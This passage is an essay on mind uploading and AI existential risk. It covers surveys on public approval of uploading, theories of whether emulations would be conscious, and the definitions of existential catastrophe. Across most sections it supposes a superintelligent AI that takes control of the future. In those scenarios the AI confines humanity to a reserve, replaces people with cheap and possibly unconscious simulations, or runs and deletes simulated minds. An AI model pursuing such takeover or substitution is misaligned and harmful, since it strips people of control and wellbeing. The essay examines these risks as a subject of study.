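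Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* explains why the leading theories of personal identity make uploading hard to survive. These theories treat a mind as a particular thing, like one copy of a novel. Goldwater argues that a person can be transmitted to a computer only if a mind is abstract, like the novel itself, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. If he is right, an AI could sell the same person to several buyers, and that person could be happy in one place and wretched in another.

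Researchers have mostly asked the public whether uploading is morally acceptable, which is a different question. For *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

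Participants rated his decision about 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. The average was 4.58 among those who believed there is no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers. People who felt more strongly that their own life mattered in the wider scheme of things approved slightly less.

The story makes uploading easy to approve of, since the scientist chooses it and is described as waking up afterwards. People's reactions to it are therefore weak evidence of what they would think of an AI that uploaded all of humanity without asking, or of whether they would expect to wake up themselves.

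*Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Kaj_Sotala, 2018) describes four earlier studies, with 952 participants, which found that people who were anxious about death were more accepting of uploading. So were people who condemned suicide, which would be odd if they saw uploading as suicide. Science fiction fans also approved more, while people easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less.

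*Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, a newer study by Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), gets closer to what a substitute life might be like. Its 128 participants spent about 71 minutes on a website that followed two uploaded characters through clips from a television series and a video game. One character lives as an avatar in a virtual world, and the other has a physical body. Just over half of the participants would want a physical body, and many others said it would depend on the kind of body. Living as an avatar, which would take the AI the fewest resources, was the least popular choice.

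In the 2020 survey, 77% of philosophers also said they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Emulated people could have one another for company, so their world needn't be as hollow as Nozick's. But if an AI saved resources by emulating Jack and faking his friends, his life would be very close to life in the experience machine.

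### Whether a simulated human would be conscious

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing color. If emulations aren't conscious, even people who volunteer to be emulated get nothing from it, even if their emulations act happy.

Functionalists think that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. David Chalmers supports a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, so your behaviour never changes. If your consciousness faded during the operation, at some stage you would barely see colours but still sincerely insist that the sunset was dazzling. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that your consciousness would probably remain.

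Critics can answer that perhaps no chip can do everything a neuron does. You would also describe the sunset the same way whatever had happened to your experience, so your description is no evidence that the experience survived.

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different conclusion. Φ, the theory's measure of a system, is how far the system's parts, acting together, determine its own past and future states beyond what they would determine separately. On this theory, a system with a high enough Φ is conscious. Φ is a property of the physical machine, not the program. Defenders of the theory think that an ordinary computer has a very low Φ whatever it runs, because each of its components directly affects only a few others at a time.

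In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues used toy circuits to show that a simple computer could reproduce everything another system did without having the same causal structure. If consciousness depends on that structure, an emulation of Jack on ordinary chips would feel nothing, while one on hardware wired like a brain might be conscious.

Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a view of this kind in 2025, arguing that consciousness probably has to do with being alive. Neurons have to keep themselves alive as well as pass on signals, and much of the brain's work is keeping the body within limits it can survive. Seth doubts that what a brain computes can be separated from what it is made of, as software can be separated from a laptop.

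John Searle made an older argument for the same conclusion, that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anybody wet. Functionalists answer that a computer that simulates addition really does add. Both examples are correct, so the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like rain or addition.

Experiments haven't settled it. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, a functionalist rival which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronised activity at the back of the brain, and global workspace theory predicted a burst at the front when an image disappeared. The team found little of either. Even clear support for one theory wouldn't have shown whether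 emulations are conscious, because everyone in the study had a living brain.

Experts are divided as well. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but only 33% favoured it. In the same survey, 39% thought some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected the idea.

In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to 2,657 neuroscientists. 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 35% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that other physical materials could carry out. Many of them therefore think that the mind is nothing more than brain activity without also thinking that a computer could take over from the brain.

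These percentages are approximate because only 1.39% of the researchers invited replied. Participants could agree with several statements, and 37% endorsed dualism, the view that the mental and the physical are two separate things that interact.

An AI that only wanted its humans to be convincing would have no reason to wait to find out whether people simulated on conventional chips would be conscious. If those chips needed the fewest resources, it would use them, and the simulated people would all say that they were conscious. It would use more resources to run people on brain-like hardware, or to keep living brains, only if it wanted humans who have experiences and doubted that conventional chips could provide them.

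### Rich worlds with nobody in them, and crowded ones

Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence* about a future full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children". He imagined emulated workers competing for jobs and gradually losing whatever didn't help them compete, such as play or idle conversation, until what remained was very productive but had no experiences.

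A single AI has no competitors, but saving resources could have the same effect as competition. The AI might remove the parts of a simulated mind that never change how the person behaves, and consciousness might depend on one of those parts. The simulated people could then go to work, throw parties and write memoirs without being conscious.

The opposite worry is that simulated people are conscious and very numerous. An AI that had enclosed the Sun might use about two billionths of the Sun's output to keep the Earth lit, with most of that energy lost along the way. If each simulated person needed one kilowatt, roughly what an emulation might use on today's chips, the same power would run 760 trillion of them, about 95,000 for every person now alive. If one in a million had a terrible life, 760 million simulated people would be suffering, equal to nearly a tenth of the present human population.

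Even if there is only a one in ten chance that the simulations feel anything, the expected number of people suffering is still 76 million. An AI might also run simulated people for research and delete them afterwards, which Bostrom called "mind crime".

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to be less afraid. Unlike a farmer with hens, a superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing by making them miserable. Once it had set aside some resources for them, it could give them about as good a life as those resources allowed.

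This is fairly reassuring about people whom an AI keeps for their own sake, but less so if the AI wants humans to do something for it, such as approve of it or keep producing text. Those humans would be in much the same position as the hens, and an AI that could design them from scratch might leave out whatever made them object.

### The loss of the long-run future

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. LessWrong's *Existential risk* quotes him defining it as a risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

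Permanent confinement fits both definitions even if nobody dies. Suppose an AI gives humanity the solar system and keeps everything else in the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, people get one star out of 4 × 10^20. They might live happily for billions of years, but none of them could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the AI, and when the Sun died they would depend on the AI's generosity. They would have even less if the AI confined them to a reserve on Earth.

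By these standards, the catastrophe happens when humanity permanently loses control of its future. Whether the AI then keeps real people or a substitute hardly changes how much of the universe is lost, but it matters enormously to the people alive at the time, most of whom probably care more about living than about distant galaxies. Soares imagined Christiano making roughly this complaint about how Soares talked to the public.

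Bostrom's wording also covers the AI, which would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Killing every human therefore wouldn't annihilate such life. Whether the outcome was a catastrophe would depend on what the AI did with the future.

Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that replacing *Homo sapiens* needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are as intelligent and as capable of wellbeing as humans are. Even an AI that felt nothing could avoid causing a catastrophe if it created many other beings with good lives. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, which she measures by how much would be lost if humanity painlessly died out at once.

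She also points out that nobody can know whether an oppressive regime will be permanent, so it may be better to define a catastrophe by the loss of expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI later gives people in a reserve an equal share of the universe. That would be worth hoping for, but about 99% of the expected value would still be lost.

How bad substitution is therefore depends on whose welfare counts. A classical utilitarian could prefer 760 trillion happy simulated people to eight billion real ones on a reserve, provided the simulations were conscious. Someone who cares only about how things go for particular people would choose the reserve, because the trillions who might have lived in other galaxies will never exist and so lose nothing.
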